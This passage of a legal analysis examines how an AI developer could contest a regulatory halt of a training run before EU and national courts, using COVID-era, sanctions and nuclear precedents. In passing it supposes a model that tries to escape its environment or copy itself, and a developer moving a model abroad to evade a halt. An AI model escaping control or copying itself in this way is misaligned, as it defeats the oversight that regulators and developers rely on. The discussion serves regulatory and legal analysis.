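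The developer has to identify something that would stop it from catching up after the halt, such as long exclusive contracts or the cost of moving software to another model. In a market where developers often overtake one another, the Commission can argue that a lead lost during a two-month halt can be won back. The developer would then have to explain why this lead was different. It might say it was about to use the new model to speed up its own research, so a two-month delay would grow into a longer one. This is plausible, but a judge could easily dismiss it as a forecast unless the developer had internal records of how much its current models already speed up the work.

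The developer should also keep its two claims separate. If it puts a price on the lost lead, the Commission will argue that money can repair the loss, as it did with ByteDance's estimate. If the developer offers no figures, the judge may find the loss hypothetical. The safest course is to estimate the cost of the idle computers and staff, and to prove the loss of customers with contracts and market data. Even then, a company of this size would probably fail to win a suspension in most cases.

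### Weighing a possible catastrophe

If the developer did prove urgency, the balance of interests would depend on how seriously the judge took the risk. On the Commission's account, wrongly refusing to suspend the halt delays the developer by two months, whereas wrongly suspending it might lead to the release of a model that nobody could recall. The BSE ruling strongly favours the Commission here, since the judges did not wait for proof that beef had caused the deaths.

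But taken to its limit, this argument would rule out every suspension, because an authority could always describe the harm as large enough to outweigh any loss, however unlikely the harm was. The Commission should therefore have to offer specific evidence about this training run, such as a test in which an earlier version of the model tried to escape its environment. In 1996 it could at least point to ten patients. If it relied only on general warnings about AI, or let competitors continue similar runs, the developer could argue, as Du Pont did, that the authority's conduct did not fit the urgency it claimed.

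The Amazon ruling helps the Commission less than it might seem to. The vice-president deferred to the EU legislature, which had decided that large platforms pose special risks and wanted its rules applied to them quickly. In the AI Act's recitals, the legislature mentioned that models might copy themselves or escape control, but it also exempted research and development before release. The developer can argue that deferring to the legislature means respecting that exemption too.

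For a 60-day halt, the interim ruling practically decides the case, because the halt will run its full term unless the president suspends it, and a suspension may let the developer finish training before any appeal. Amazon's suspension lasted eight months, counting the temporary order, before the Court of Justice ended it. Knowing this, a judge will hesitate to lift the whole halt, so the developer should also offer a narrower alternative. Under the 2023 order in Amazon's case, for example, the company still had to compile the register but did not have to publish it. A developer could ask to continue training on computers cut off from the internet, with inspectors present, and promise not to use or release the model before the judgment. If the Commission mainly feared that the model would escape during training, it would have to explain why those safeguards were not enough.

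## Asking national courts to suspend a halt

National courts can decide on suspension much faster than the EU courts, which took between 22 and 142 days in the five cases above. German judges ruled on some COVID-19 restrictions within two days, and a French statute tells judges to aim for 48 hours. An applicant in Germany also doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. But results vary widely because they depend heavily on how the authority drafted the measure and what evidence it can produce within days.

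### The German tests

In Germany, the developer starts with an advantage because an objection or court action against an order normally suspends it automatically under section 80 of the administrative court code. To prevent this, the authority must order immediate enforcement and explain in writing why the public interest requires it. In a decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2021), a Bavarian court required a special interest in enforcement, beyond the general interest in carrying out lawful orders. The authority may omit the written explanation if it expressly issues the order as an emergency measure against imminent danger. Urgent orders by police officers always take effect at once.

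The developer can then ask the administrative court under section 80(5) to restore the suspension, even before bringing its main action. The judges first estimate whether that action would succeed. The Verwaltungsgericht Koblenz (2023) explained that this estimate matters when the outcome is clearly foreseeable, since nobody has a legitimate interest in enforcing an obviously unlawful order.

If the outcome is uncertain, the judges weigh the interests. According to a teaching outline from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, the court resolves doubts in favour of enforcement if a statute rules out automatic suspension. If the authority itself ordered immediate enforcement, the court must restore the suspension unless the public interest outweighs the applicant's. A Land that relied on its general clause would usually be in the second, weaker position.

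If the Land halted training by regulation instead, the developer would apply to the higher administrative court under section 47(6). That court may suspend a regulation if doing so is urgently necessary to prevent serious disadvantages or for other important reasons. It also starts by looking at the main case's chances of success.

A developer can normally apply to the Federal Constitutional Court only after the administrative courts have refused relief, and that court uses a different test. As Verfassungsblog's *Schutzlos in Karlsruhe* explains, it weighs the harm of leaving an unconstitutional measure in force against the harm of suspending a measure that later proves constitutional. It does not consider the complaint's chances of success unless the complaint is inadmissible or clearly unfounded. In a ruling on the 2021 curfew, the court applied an especially strict version of this test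 because the applicants wanted it to suspend a statute.

A business will struggle to win this comparison when lives may be at stake. In November 2020 the court refused to suspend Bavaria's closure of restaurants (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Erfolgloser Eilantrag gegen Untersagung des Gastronomiebetriebs zwecks Covid-19-Eindämmung*, 2020). Twelve days later the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia ruled against gym operators on similar grounds, although it gave their interests considerable weight (VerfGH NRW, 2020). A halted developer would be at a greater disadvantage, because one half of the comparison assumes that the authority was right about the danger. The developer therefore has to win in the administrative courts, where it can still argue that the danger is unproven.

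### The French 48-hour procedure

In France, a developer could use the *référé-liberté*, an emergency application to protect a fundamental freedom, such as the freedom to run a business. The developer must show that a public authority has infringed such a freedom in a serious and manifestly illegal way, and that it needs protection within about 48 hours. The judge can order any measure necessary to protect the freedom. Judges aim to rule within 48 hours but sometimes take longer. A challenge to a prefect's order starts in the local administrative court, while a challenge to a national decree goes directly to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

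Because the illegality must be manifest, this is a poor way to settle a disputed reading of the AI Act. The developer could also apply for a *référé-suspension*, which requires urgency but only a serious doubt about legality. Although it has no 48-hour target and requires a main action, it would probably suit the developer better.

### Why the COVID rulings differed

In autumn 2020, several German states barred hotels from accommodating tourists from areas with high infection rates. On 15 and 16 October, courts suspended these bans in Baden-Württemberg, Lower Saxony and Brandenburg but left them in force in Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2020).

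In Lower Saxony, the court suspended the ban on 15 October, two days after a holiday-park operator applied, according to the Niedersächsisches Oberverwaltungsgericht's *Beherbergungsverbot in Niedersachsen vorläufig außer Vollzug gesetzt* (2020). The judges accepted that infections were rising sharply and that the state could act. But when they asked how many recent infections came from travel within Germany, the state had no usable figures. The regulation also didn't make clear whether a short stay in a risk area meant that a person was "from" there. In Schleswig-Holstein, by contrast, the judges considered the legal outcome open and weighed the consequences. They held that the government did not have to wait until infections reached the level of the risk areas.

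The same panel of judges could also reach opposite results within days. On 27 October the higher administrative court of Saxony-Anhalt suspended the state's hotel ban, as the Oberverwaltungsgericht Sachsen-Anhalt's *Beherbergungsverbot in Sachsen-Anhalt vorläufig außer Vollzug gesetzt* (2020) reports. The court thought the ban suitable and necessary but disproportionate, because day trips and private stays remained legal. Eight days later the same panel refused a large hotel chain's request to suspend a stricter ban, according to the court's press release *Oberverwaltungsgericht hält das … touristische Beherbergungsverbot für verhältnismäßig* (2020).

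By then the hotel ban was part of a wider partial lockdown meant to reduce contact everywhere. In October the court had held the lack of evidence about hotels against the state. In November it noted that the source of more than three quarters of infections was unknown, so transmission in hotels was possible. It also considered the state's offer of financial aid to the affected businesses. An authority that offered compensation to a halted developer could rely on that point in defending the halt.

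French rulings followed a similar pattern. On 18 May 2020 the Conseil d'État ordered the government to replace its general ban on gatherings in places of worship within eight days. The government allowed gatherings of up to ten people elsewhere, and the judge found the ban disproportionate. In December the Conseil d'État refused to reopen ski lifts and theatres because the epidemic had worsened. It accepted that closing theatres seriously affected several freedoms, but did not consider the closure manifestly illegal.

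The table shows how long each ruling took, counted from the application where the filing date is available and otherwise from when the measure was adopted or took effect.

| Measure | Count starts | Ruling | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel ban, Lower Saxony | Application, 13 October 2020 | 15 October | 2 | Suspended |
| Hotel ban, Saxony-Anhalt | Application, 19 October 2020 | 27 October | 8 | Suspended |
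| Partial lockdown, Saxony-Anhalt | Start of restrictions, 2 November 2020 | 4 November | 2 | Refused |
| Worship ban, France | Decree, 11 May 2020 | 18 May | 7 | Government ordered to relax ban |
| Ski lifts, France | Decree, 4 December 2020 | 11 December | 7 | Refused |
| Theatres, France | Decree, 14 December 2020 | 23 December | 9 | Refused |

These cases suggest that a developer is more likely to succeed by challenging the design of the halt than by denying that AI is dangerous. Jens Elo Petersen Rytter, a law professor in Copenhagen, argues in the Nordic Journal of European Law (2025) that judges should defer more on the existence of a threat than on the measures taken against it. If the authority stopped one training run but let a competitor continue a similar one, a judge could criticise that without expertise in machine learning.

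### The Dutch curfew

A developer that wins at first instance may lose the benefit of the ruling within hours. In January 2021, the Dutch government's expert advisers recommended a curfew because more contagious COVID variants were spreading. The government imposed one from 9 p.m. to 4.30 a.m., starting on 23 January, under an emergency statute that let it act before parliament had legislated. Viruswaarheid, a foundation opposed to the government's COVID policy, challenged the curfew in summary proceedings, and the court in The Hague heard the case on 11 February.

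On the morning of 16 February the Rechtbank Den Haag (2021) ordered the state to end the curfew immediately. The judge held that the statute covered only emergencies that allowed no delay, such as an unexpected dike breach. The government had considered a curfew well before introducing it and had found time for a debate in parliament. The judge also doubted that the curfew was necessary, since the experts had no proof that it would substantially reduce infections. Their forecasts had not separated the effect of the curfew from the effect of advice, introduced at the same time, to receive only one visitor a day.

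The state appealed that day and asked the appeal court to suspend the judgment. The hearing stalled when Viruswaarheid challenged the judges for bias, partly because the court had called it "Viruswaanzin" (virus insanity) (University of Groningen, *A day of court cases in the Netherlands*). The challenge failed, and the appeal court restored the curfew 23 minutes before it was due to begin that evening (van Deursen and Vetzo, *Het avondklokoordeel in context*, 2021), so the Netherlands did not have a night without one. The court gave more weight to the state's interest in continuity than to Viruswaarheid's interest in an immediate end to the curfew (Mollet, *The Saga Continues*, 2021).

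Parliament meanwhile passed a new statute, which became the legal basis for the curfew on 22 February, as the justice minister, Grapperhaus (2021), told the Senate in *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*. Four days later the Gerechtshof Den Haag (2021) overturned the original judgment. The court reasoned that it would be illogical to let the government use its emergency power after a dike had broken but not when a breach threatened. It held that the government could rely on its expert advisers and did not have to prove that the hospitals would otherwise be overloaded. It also held that a judge in summary proceedings should intervene only if the state had made clearly wrong choices or had no legal basis for its action.

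The advocate-general, who advises the Dutch Supreme Court, recommended dismissing Viruswaarheid's further appeal in December 2021, according to the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport's *Lopende rechtszaken inzake COVID-19* (2022). The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in March 2022. The state had won every other challenge to its COVID policy that appears in the published part of that memo and had reached a ruling.

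The case is discouraging for a developer, but it suggests leading with a challenge to the halt's legal basis. Van Deursen and Vetzo observe that judges in Dutch summary proceedings refuse to settle a "battle of experts", while both curfew rulings appear to have examined the legal basis more closely than the choice of measure. A challenge to the legal basis would therefore get a fuller review. Its success might not last, though, because parliament can repair a faulty legal basis, and in this case it did so in less than a week.

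German law carries a similar risk. An authority's appeal does not normally suspend a ruling in the developer's favour, but the higher administrative court can suspend it provisionally. If the developer won on day 10 and the higher court suspended the ruling on day 15, the developer would gain five days of training and save €20 million in idle costs before having to stop again.

### When the order carries out an EU decision

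The national tests become much stricter if the developer asks a German court to suspend an order because the EU act behind it is invalid. The conditions come from two rulings of the Court of Justice. In *Zuckerfabrik Süderdithmarschen* (Joined Cases C-143/88 and C-92/89, 1991), German sugar producers contested a levy that the German authorities collected under an EU regulation. The Court held that a national judge may suspend such a measure only on these conditions:

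- The judge has serious doubts about the validity of the EU act and refers the question to the Court of Justice, unless the question is already pending there.
- The case is urgent because the applicant would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage.
- The judge takes due account of the EU's interest in applying its law.

The Court added that, in principle, purely financial damage is not irreparable. In *Atlanta*, the 1995 case brought by banana importers, it extended these conditions to orders that give an applicant something new, such as an import licence. National judges must also respect what the EU courts have already decided about the act, and consider what would happen if courts across the EU granted similar relief.

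The developer would thus face the same problem in a German court as in Luxembourg. This gives the Land a reason to present its order as the execution of a Commission decision, but it would have to identify an EU act that required the halt. A Commission request addressed to the developer would not be enough, because it does not require a German authority to seal a building.

If the developer instead argues that the German order breaches the AI Act, the validity of EU law is not in dispute. Under *Unibet* (Case C-432/05, 2007), national judges then apply their own tests for interim relief, as long as these are no less favourable than in comparable domestic cases and do not make relief practically impossible. The Land therefore has to either find a Commission decision to carry out or act on its own authority, in which case the developer can object that only the Commission may enforce the AI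 Act rules at issue.

### Courts and AI services

The closest AI cases concern personal data, and in several of them the company complied before a judge ruled. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and negotiated with the authority, which set conditions for its return. The service resumed on 28 April, after OpenAI had changed its privacy notices and given users a way to object to the use of their data for training.

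In January 2025 the same authority imposed a similar order on the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, after they told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

OpenAI did go to court over a later €15 million fine for its handling of personal data. The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, almost three years after ChatGPT had returned to Italy. A company can still recover a fine after such a delay, but a ruling that late could not have undone the month in which OpenAI had no Italian users.

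In Ireland the regulator had to go to court itself. In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission urgently asked the High Court to restrict X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days X undertook to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended on 4 September, when X agreed to make the undertaking permanent, so the judge never decided whether the training was lawful. The undertaking did not prevent X from training Grok on other material.

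On 23 May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from using public Facebook and Instagram posts to train its AI. A consumer organisation had sought an injunction before the training was due to start on 27 May. After a summary examination, the court held that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and could not achieve its aim equally well by less intrusive means. It took into account that users could object and that Meta had taken steps to make individuals harder to identify. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, had also decided not to intervene. In August 2025 the higher regional court in Schleswig rejected a similar application by a Dutch foundation for lack of urgency.

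A developer could cite the Cologne ruling to show that training is a legitimate commercial activity and that safeguards count in the developer's favour. But that case concerned privacy, and a private organisation was asking for the ban. In a halt case, a public authority would already have imposed the ban and would be warning of physical danger. The regulator's view also helped Meta in Cologne, but the regulator would be the developer's opponent under the example order.

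### The German variant of the example order

The developer's lawyers should first check whether the Land ordered immediate enforcement and gave proper reasons. If it did not, and no statute or emergency exception applies, an objection or court action lets training resume lawfully. The authority could correct the mistake within hours, so this might gain the developer only a day. Some courts lift immediate enforcement if the reasons are boilerplate, but the authority can then order it again with better reasons.

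The developer should apply under section 80(5) on the day it receives the order. It can also ask the judges for a short provisional order that lasts until they have read the files, although they would probably be as reluctant to grant one as the General Court's president. A final interim ruling on day 10 would save the developer up to 50 days of the halt, or €200 million. At the interim stage, the loss of €4 million a day counts as a burden on the developer even though money could compensate for it.

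The application needs the order, a technical description of the training run and sworn statements on costs. The most useful evidence would probably be recent test results for the half-trained model and logs showing that it had no access to outside networks. The developer should also name any comparable runs that the authority has not halted. A statement from the developer's chief scientist that the model is safe would carry little weight without data that an outside expert could check.

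The authority needs to compile its file before it issues the order. The file should contain the incident or test that prompted the halt, an assessment by experts independent of the developer's competitors, and the reasons why inspections or a network cut-off would not be enough and why the authority chose 60 days. Lower Saxony lost its hotel ban partly because it could not answer a factual question from the judges, and an authority with only general warnings about AI would risk losing its order in the same way. If some of the evidence is classified, the authority should prepare a version it can disclose, because a German court generally cannot rely on material that the developer has had no chance to answer.

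If the authority could point to a documented escape attempt by an earlier version of the model, it would probably win, at least for the first 60 days. If the authority had no evidence about this particular run, the developer would have a good chance of getting the suspension restored, much better than in Luxembourg.

Under section 80(5), the judges can also attach conditions or a time limit to the suspension. They could require the isolated computers and inspectors already suggested for Luxembourg, and also require the developer to stop at an agreed level of capability. The developer should propose these conditions in its first application and name inspectors who could start the next morning.

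## Attacking the legal basis and the procedure

A halted developer can win without proving that its training run is safe. It can argue that the authority had no power to issue the order, relied on the wrong statute, gave inadequate reasons or never heard the developer's side. But the authority can often correct the mistake and issue the same order again, sometimes on the same day.

An emergency does not remove these requirements. Bellenghi writes in *Emergency in the Legal Reasoning of the Court of Justice* that the EU's highest court has no explicit doctrine for emergencies. It reviews restrictions on fundamental rights under its ordinary tests and can consider the emergency when it assesses proportionality. Even in an emergency, the Commission would therefore need a power to halt training under the AI Act or another EU law. In November 2023 the European Parliament proposed a Treaty clause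 that would let it and the Council grant the Commission "extraordinary powers" in an emergency (Bellenghi 2024, *The European Parliament’s Proposal for an EU State of Emergency Clause*). The member states have not adopted the clause.

### Spain's lockdown

Spain's constitution provides for three levels of emergency, called alarm, exception and siege. The government can declare a state of alarm by itself for 15 days, but it needs parliament's prior approval for a state of exception. Only exception and siege allow the suspension of fundamental rights. In March 2020 the government declared a state of alarm and banned people from the streets except for listed purposes. More than fifty members of parliament from the far-right party Vox challenged the decree.

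In July 2021 the Tribunal Constitucional (2021), Spain's constitutional court, ruled by a narrow majority that the ban had suspended freedom of movement rather than limited it, because going out had become the exception. The government should therefore have declared a state of exception. The majority accepted that the lockdown was necessary and proportionate, and objected only to the legal instrument. The court's president dissented, arguing that a right is suspended only when the competent authority formally suspends it. He thought the judges should instead have examined whether the lockdown was proportionate.

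The main ruling would not help a halted company much. The court upheld the closure of shops and restaurants, finding it a very intense limitation but not a general suspension, since many shops could stay open and restaurants could deliver. But it struck down the health minister's power to modify or extend the closures, because the minister could have used it without informing parliament. A developer could make a similar argument if an official extended a halt that they had no power to order.

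The court also limited the financial consequences of its ruling. People who had been fined could have their penalties reviewed, but the ruling was not in itself grounds for compensation, because citizens had been legally required to bear the restrictions. In 2023 Spain's Supreme Court also took a narrow view of the state's liability for the states of alarm, according to the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2023).

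### The Prague and Brussels rulings

On 23 April 2020 the Municipal Court in Prague annulled four Czech health ministry measures that restricted shops and free movement. According to the Czech website danovky.cz, the court held that only the government could impose such restrictions, and only under the Crisis Management Act. Mondaq's *Compensation for damage incurred in relation to the restrictions* notes that the court did not examine whether the measures were proportionate.

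The choice of statute affected who paid for the closures, because the Crisis Management Act gives businesses a right to compensation. CA Staff's *Liberalization of measures* (2020) suggests that the government probably relied on a public-health law to avoid paying it. A developer should therefore check whether the authority passed over a statute that would have entitled the developer to compensation.

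The court delayed the annulment until 27 April to give the government time to replace the measures. The government adopted similar restrictions under the Crisis Management Act on the day of the ruling, and the ministry withdrew its own limits on shops from midnight, according to a notice by the Czech Ministry of Health (2020). But measures under that Act last only as long as a state of emergency, so the government asked parliament to extend the emergency until 25 May, although the prime minister had thought it could end on 30 April, as 4liberty.eu reports.

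The Belgian government defended the legal basis for its COVID restrictions instead of replacing it at once. Since October 2020 the interior minister had imposed them under three general laws on civil protection, civil safety and the police. On 31 March 2021, in summary proceedings brought by the human-rights organisation Ligue des droits humains, a Brussels court held that these laws did not appear to allow the restrictions. It gave the state 30 days to end the illegality or pay €5,000 a day, up to €200,000. *L’État a trente jours pour revoir des mesures COVID* (Renders, 2021) explains that the restrictions stayed in force meanwhile and that the state could adopt identical ones by another legal route.

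The Brussels Court of Appeal reversed the order on 7 June. It considered that the three laws could, at first sight, support the restrictions. It found a procedural flaw, because the minister had failed for several months to obtain a required opinion from the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. But according to Renders (2021), *Justice et mesures COVID*, the court held that it could not set the restrictions aside for a whole population that was not party to the case. A developer that asked for relief only for itself would avoid this last difficulty.

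Parliament passed a dedicated pandemic law that August. The Constitutional Court upheld the older civil-safety law in September 2022, so the restrictions had a valid basis in that law after all.

### Stretching police powers to a training run

The COVID cases suggest that judges hesitate to rule that an authority lacks a power when lives are at risk. In the English *Dolan* case, too, the Court of Appeal read the government's lockdown powers broadly. A developer has a better chance if the authority cannot show that the conditions for using its power are met.

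In Germany, the general clause in a Land's public-order law requires a concrete danger. The Federal Administrative Court explained this limit in 2002, when it reviewed Lower Saxony's rules on dangerous dogs (case 6 CN 8.01). The Land had restricted certain breeds, but scientists could not say whether breed alone made a dog dangerous. The court held that this was only a suspicion of danger, and that the Land needed a more specific law to take precautions against it.

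The developer could say the same about a model that might escape. The authority could answer this objection with a documented escape attempt. But if it relied on experts who disagree about whether models of this size are dangerous at all, the dog case would be among the developer's best precedents.

A general clause may also become a weaker legal basis the longer a halt lasts. German courts largely accepted a general clause in the infection-protection law as a basis for the first COVID closures, partly because nobody had foreseen the pandemic. Several courts warned that the clause would not suffice indefinitely, and in November 2020 parliament added a list of specific measures to the law. A court might likewise accept a general clause for a first 60-day halt but expect a specific law by the third or fourth renewal.

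A legislature can pass that law quickly, as the Dutch parliament did for the curfew. But Germany's parliament could not simply pass a statute against one developer, because Article 19(1) of the Basic Law forbids laws that restrict certain fundamental rights in a single case only.

### The Biblis reactors

The closest precedent for a halt comes from nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government decided that the country's oldest reactors should shut down for three months. On 18 March the state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to stop its two reactors at Biblis. RWE complied but sued, arguing that the reactors met the safety requirements.

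Hesse's highest administrative court ruled on 27 February 2013 that the Biblis order was unlawful because RWE had not had enough opportunity to respond, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. The Federal Administrative Court left that ruling in place. Hesse's environment ministry could have skipped the hearing if it had needed to act immediately, but the government had announced its plans on 14 and 15 March 2011, so there was time for at least a short one.

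The legal basis was also doubtful. According to the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2011), the government's public statements had left unclear whether it wanted to suspend a recent law extending the reactors' lives or to inspect the plants under the Atomic Energy Act. The Öko-Institut (2011), an environmental research institute, argued that the authorities had to fully assess whether there was a danger, or grounds to suspect one, and had not done so for any of the seven reactors the institute considered.

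The order expired in June 2011, and by the time RWE won its case, a new law had closed the plants permanently. The ruling therefore did not restart the reactors, but it helped RWE prepare a claim for damages. A developer could be in the same position if a permanent ban followed a 60-day halt.

### What urgency excuses

If the Commission orders the halt, Article 94 of the AI Act gives the developer the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least ten working days to comment before imposing it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission would almost certainly claim urgency, since the developer could keep training during those ten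 working days.

*Kadi* (C-402/05 P) is the leading case on acting against someone before hearing them. In October 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after the United Nations had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. In September 2008 the Court of Justice held that the EU did not have to hear him or show him the evidence before the freeze, because a warning would have let him move his money. But it had to give him its reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, and then let him reply. In almost seven years it had done neither, so the Court annulled the freeze as far as it concerned him.

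The Commission could argue that warning a developer would let it copy its model to a data centre outside the EU, just as warning the target of an asset freeze would let it move its money. The comparison is reasonable, but it would be less convincing if the AI Office had been discussing the training run with the developer for weeks. RT France argued that it should have been heard before its broadcasts were banned, and lost because the General Court accepted that they had to stop quickly. Even so, under *Kadi* a developer that received an unexplained order should get the grounds within days.

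The EU courts annul a decision for lack of a hearing only if the hearing might have changed the outcome. The developer can show this most easily by setting out the safeguards it would have offered. It should send this offer to the Commission on the first day, so that nobody can later say it invented the offer for the lawsuit.

An authority must also give reasons for an urgent measure. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court ruled a closure of swimming pools and gyms unlawful because the health ministry had not sufficiently explained it, according to Radio Prague International's *Court rules closure of swimming pools, sports facilities and fitness centres*. The reasons for a halt can be short, but they should be specific to the training run it stops.

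### Secret evidence

An authority may have evidence it does not want to disclose, such as an intelligence report or a test that shows how to make a model attack a computer network. After the 2008 judgment, the Commission gave Kadi a summary of the reasons, received his comments and froze his assets again. He challenged that decision too, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice confirmed the decision's annulment because no evidence supported the allegations against him.

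In that judgment (C-584/10 P), the Court also explained how judges should handle secret evidence. The authority must substantiate at least one sufficient reason for its decision. The judges examine any claim that security prevents disclosure. If the claim is justified, they may accept a summary for the person concerned and take into account that he could not answer the full evidence. If it is not justified and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, they decide without it.

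Since then, Article 105 of the General Court's rules of procedure has allowed the judges to see material that affects the security of the EU or its member states without showing it to the other side. In exceptional cases they may base their judgment on it, but only as far as strictly necessary.

The Commission might rely on secret information supplied by someone else. In 2008 the Council, which represents the member states, kept the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, on the EU's terrorist list because of information from France. France refused to show part of it even to the judges. The General Court held that it could not review the listing properly and annulled it. Before basing a halt on an intelligence service's findings, the Commission should therefore make sure that the service would let the judges read them.

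### Renewals and orders against one company

The same case is useful against a renewed halt. On appeal (C-27/09 P, 2011), the Court of Justice held that the need for surprise could justify freezing a group's funds without a hearing the first time, but not keeping them frozen without one. The Council should have disclosed its new evidence and heard the group before renewing the listing. A developer whose run has already stopped can make a similar argument, since renewing the halt doesn't depend on surprise. If the Commission planned to renew the example order on day 60, it should send the developer its evidence by about day 45.

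The renewal also needs its own reasons. The authority should explain what it learned during the first 60 days and why the danger continues. If it copies the original reasons, the developer can argue that the authority never reconsidered the matter. The developer can also cite *Sentencia 183/2021*, in which Spain's constitutional court struck down a six-month extension of the second state of alarm, partly because parliament had approved it without knowing which restrictions would apply.

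A halt order can lawfully name a single developer, but doing so gives that developer stronger procedural rights. An authority that stops one company's training run normally has to hear that company, whereas it usually does not have to hear each company when it regulates a whole industry. It also has to explain why it chose that company. Failing to address a competitor's similar run would leave a gap in the reasons and might suggest that the authority wanted to help that competitor. An EU court can annul an act for misuse of powers if the authority's real aim differed from its stated one, but applicants rarely prove this.

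### Repairing a flawed order

How the authority can repair the order depends on the flaw:

| Flaw | Repair in Luxembourg | Repair in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The authority had no power | The competent authority issues a new order, or the legislature creates the power | The same |
| Wrong statute | New decision under the right one, if its conditions are met | Judges may uphold the order under another statute if this does not change its substance |
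| No hearing | New decision after a hearing | A later hearing, if the authority genuinely reconsiders the order |
| Inadequate reasons | New decision; the Commission cannot supply missing reasons for the first time in court | The authority can add reasons during the case, but cannot invent a weighing of interests that never took place |

German authorities have more room to fix an order while the lawsuit continues. If they omitted a required hearing, they can generally still hold it until the end of the last court proceedings that examine the facts, so judges deciding on interim relief often give little weight to the omission. But on the prevailing view, the authority can no longer fix this flaw once the order has expired.

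Courts often leave a flawed measure in force while the authority repairs it. They did so in four of these six cases, which are not a representative sample:

| Measure and ruling | Time allowed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze of Kadi's assets, 2008 | Up to three months | New freeze within that time, later annulled |
| Iranian group's listing, 2008 | None | The Council removed the group in January 2009 |
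| Czech shop and movement limits, 2020 | Four days | The government adopted similar limits the same day |
| Dutch curfew, 2021 | None | The appeal court restored it the same day |
| Belgian COVID restrictions, 2021 | 30 days | The state won on appeal |
| Czech travel rules, 2021 | Five days | The ministry issued new rules before the deadline |

The ruling on the travel rules is described in danovky.cz's *Municipal Court holds protective measure contrary to law*.

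A four-day delay would cost the developer in the example order €16 million, and a 30-day delay €120 million. A three-month delay would outlast the halt. Article 264 TFEU lets the judges in Luxembourg maintain the effects of an act they annul, and the Commission would certainly ask them to. The developer could reply that the Commission had known about the flaw since the application and had months to correct it. German administrative courts have no comparable general power to leave an unlawful order in force, so a developer that won there before day 60 could restart at once, unless the authority had a corrected order ready.

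## Which rights a halted developer can invoke

A halt may violate the developer's rights even if the authority had the power to stop the run, heard the developer and gave proper reasons. The developer would mainly invoke the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property, freedom of expression and freedom of scientific research. For each right, it must first show that the halt interferes with something the right protects. If it does, judges ask whether the danger justified the interference.

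The available rights depend on who gave the order. The Charter contains all four rights. The ECHR protects property and expression but has no separate freedom to conduct a business, so a developer halted by a British minister would have to present its business loss as a loss of property. In Germany, Article 12 of the Basic Law protects occupational freedom, which covers business activity. Companies from Germany and other EU states can claim it, but a company based in the United States generally cannot. An American developer would therefore want a German or Irish subsidiary among the claimants, but this helps only if that subsidiary runs the training or owns the computers.

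### The freedom to conduct a business

Article 16 of the Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". Most of the freedoms around it carry no such qualification, and the Court of Justice relied on this difference in *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). Sky, a pay-television company, had exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. The public broadcaster ORF at first paid Sky €700 a minute for short news extracts. Austria then implemented an EU directive that limited Sky's fee to the extra cost of giving ORF access to its satellite signal, which was zero.

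The Court accepted that Article 16 covers economic activity, freedom of contract and free competition, and that the directive restricted Sky's business. But it held that authorities may subject this freedom to "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest, as quoted in *The (low) cost of balancing broadcasting rights with the public interest* (2013). Judges must consider this when they assess proportionality. The EU legislature could therefore put the public's access to information ahead of Sky's freedom to set a price.

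A developer might do better under the Basic Law. The Austrian body that referred the case to Luxembourg pointed out that the German and Austrian constitutional courts had both considered free short reporting disproportionate.

Companies have had more success with Article 16 since then. In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), a Greek cement producer wanted to close a plant, but Greek law allowed the authorities to block collective redundancies after considering the labour market, the company's situation and the national economy. The CJEU held that a state may have such a veto in principle, but that its criteria must not be "general and imprecise", as Irish Legal News' *Legal criteria for opposing collective redundancies cannot be general and imprecise* reports. It found the Greek law incompatible with the freedom of establishment, read together with Article 16. *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour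 law* criticises the judgment as "irretrievably bourgeois".

A halted developer could argue that a power to act against any "danger to public safety" is as vague as the Greek criteria. The authority would answer that German courts have spent decades defining what counts as a concrete danger, as in the dangerous-dogs case, while employers could not tell what the Greek criteria meant. The argument would be stronger against an order lasting "until the risk is acceptable", because the developer could not know what it had to do to restart.

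The Charter also forbids any limit that destroys the essence of a right. In the 2013 *Alemo-Herron* case, the Court of Justice found that binding a private employer to future pay agreements it had no part in negotiating could affect the "very essence" of the freedom to conduct a business. Social Europe contrasts this with *AGET Iraklis*, where the Court considered that the veto merely set a framework for redundancies. A 60-day pause would almost certainly count as a framework too. A developer can therefore easily bring a claim under Article 16, but the article offers little protection against a halt.

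### What counts as a possession

Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the ECHR (A1P1) protects "possessions". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), the term's meaning does not depend on how national law classifies an asset. It covers physical things, contractual rights, licences, intellectual property and the clientele that a professional practice has built up. It also covers a "legitimate expectation" of obtaining an asset, if a legal provision or a legal act such as a court decision supports that expectation. Future income counts only if the applicant has already earned it or has an enforceable claim to it.

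The developer's own computers are plainly possessions. If it rents them, it can rely on its contract with the data centre, but any claim over the computers themselves belongs to their owner. Customers who already pay for its released models may count as goodwill, but potential buyers of the new one do not. Spending on idle computers is easier to connect to a possession than the revenue the developer hoped to earn from the finished model.

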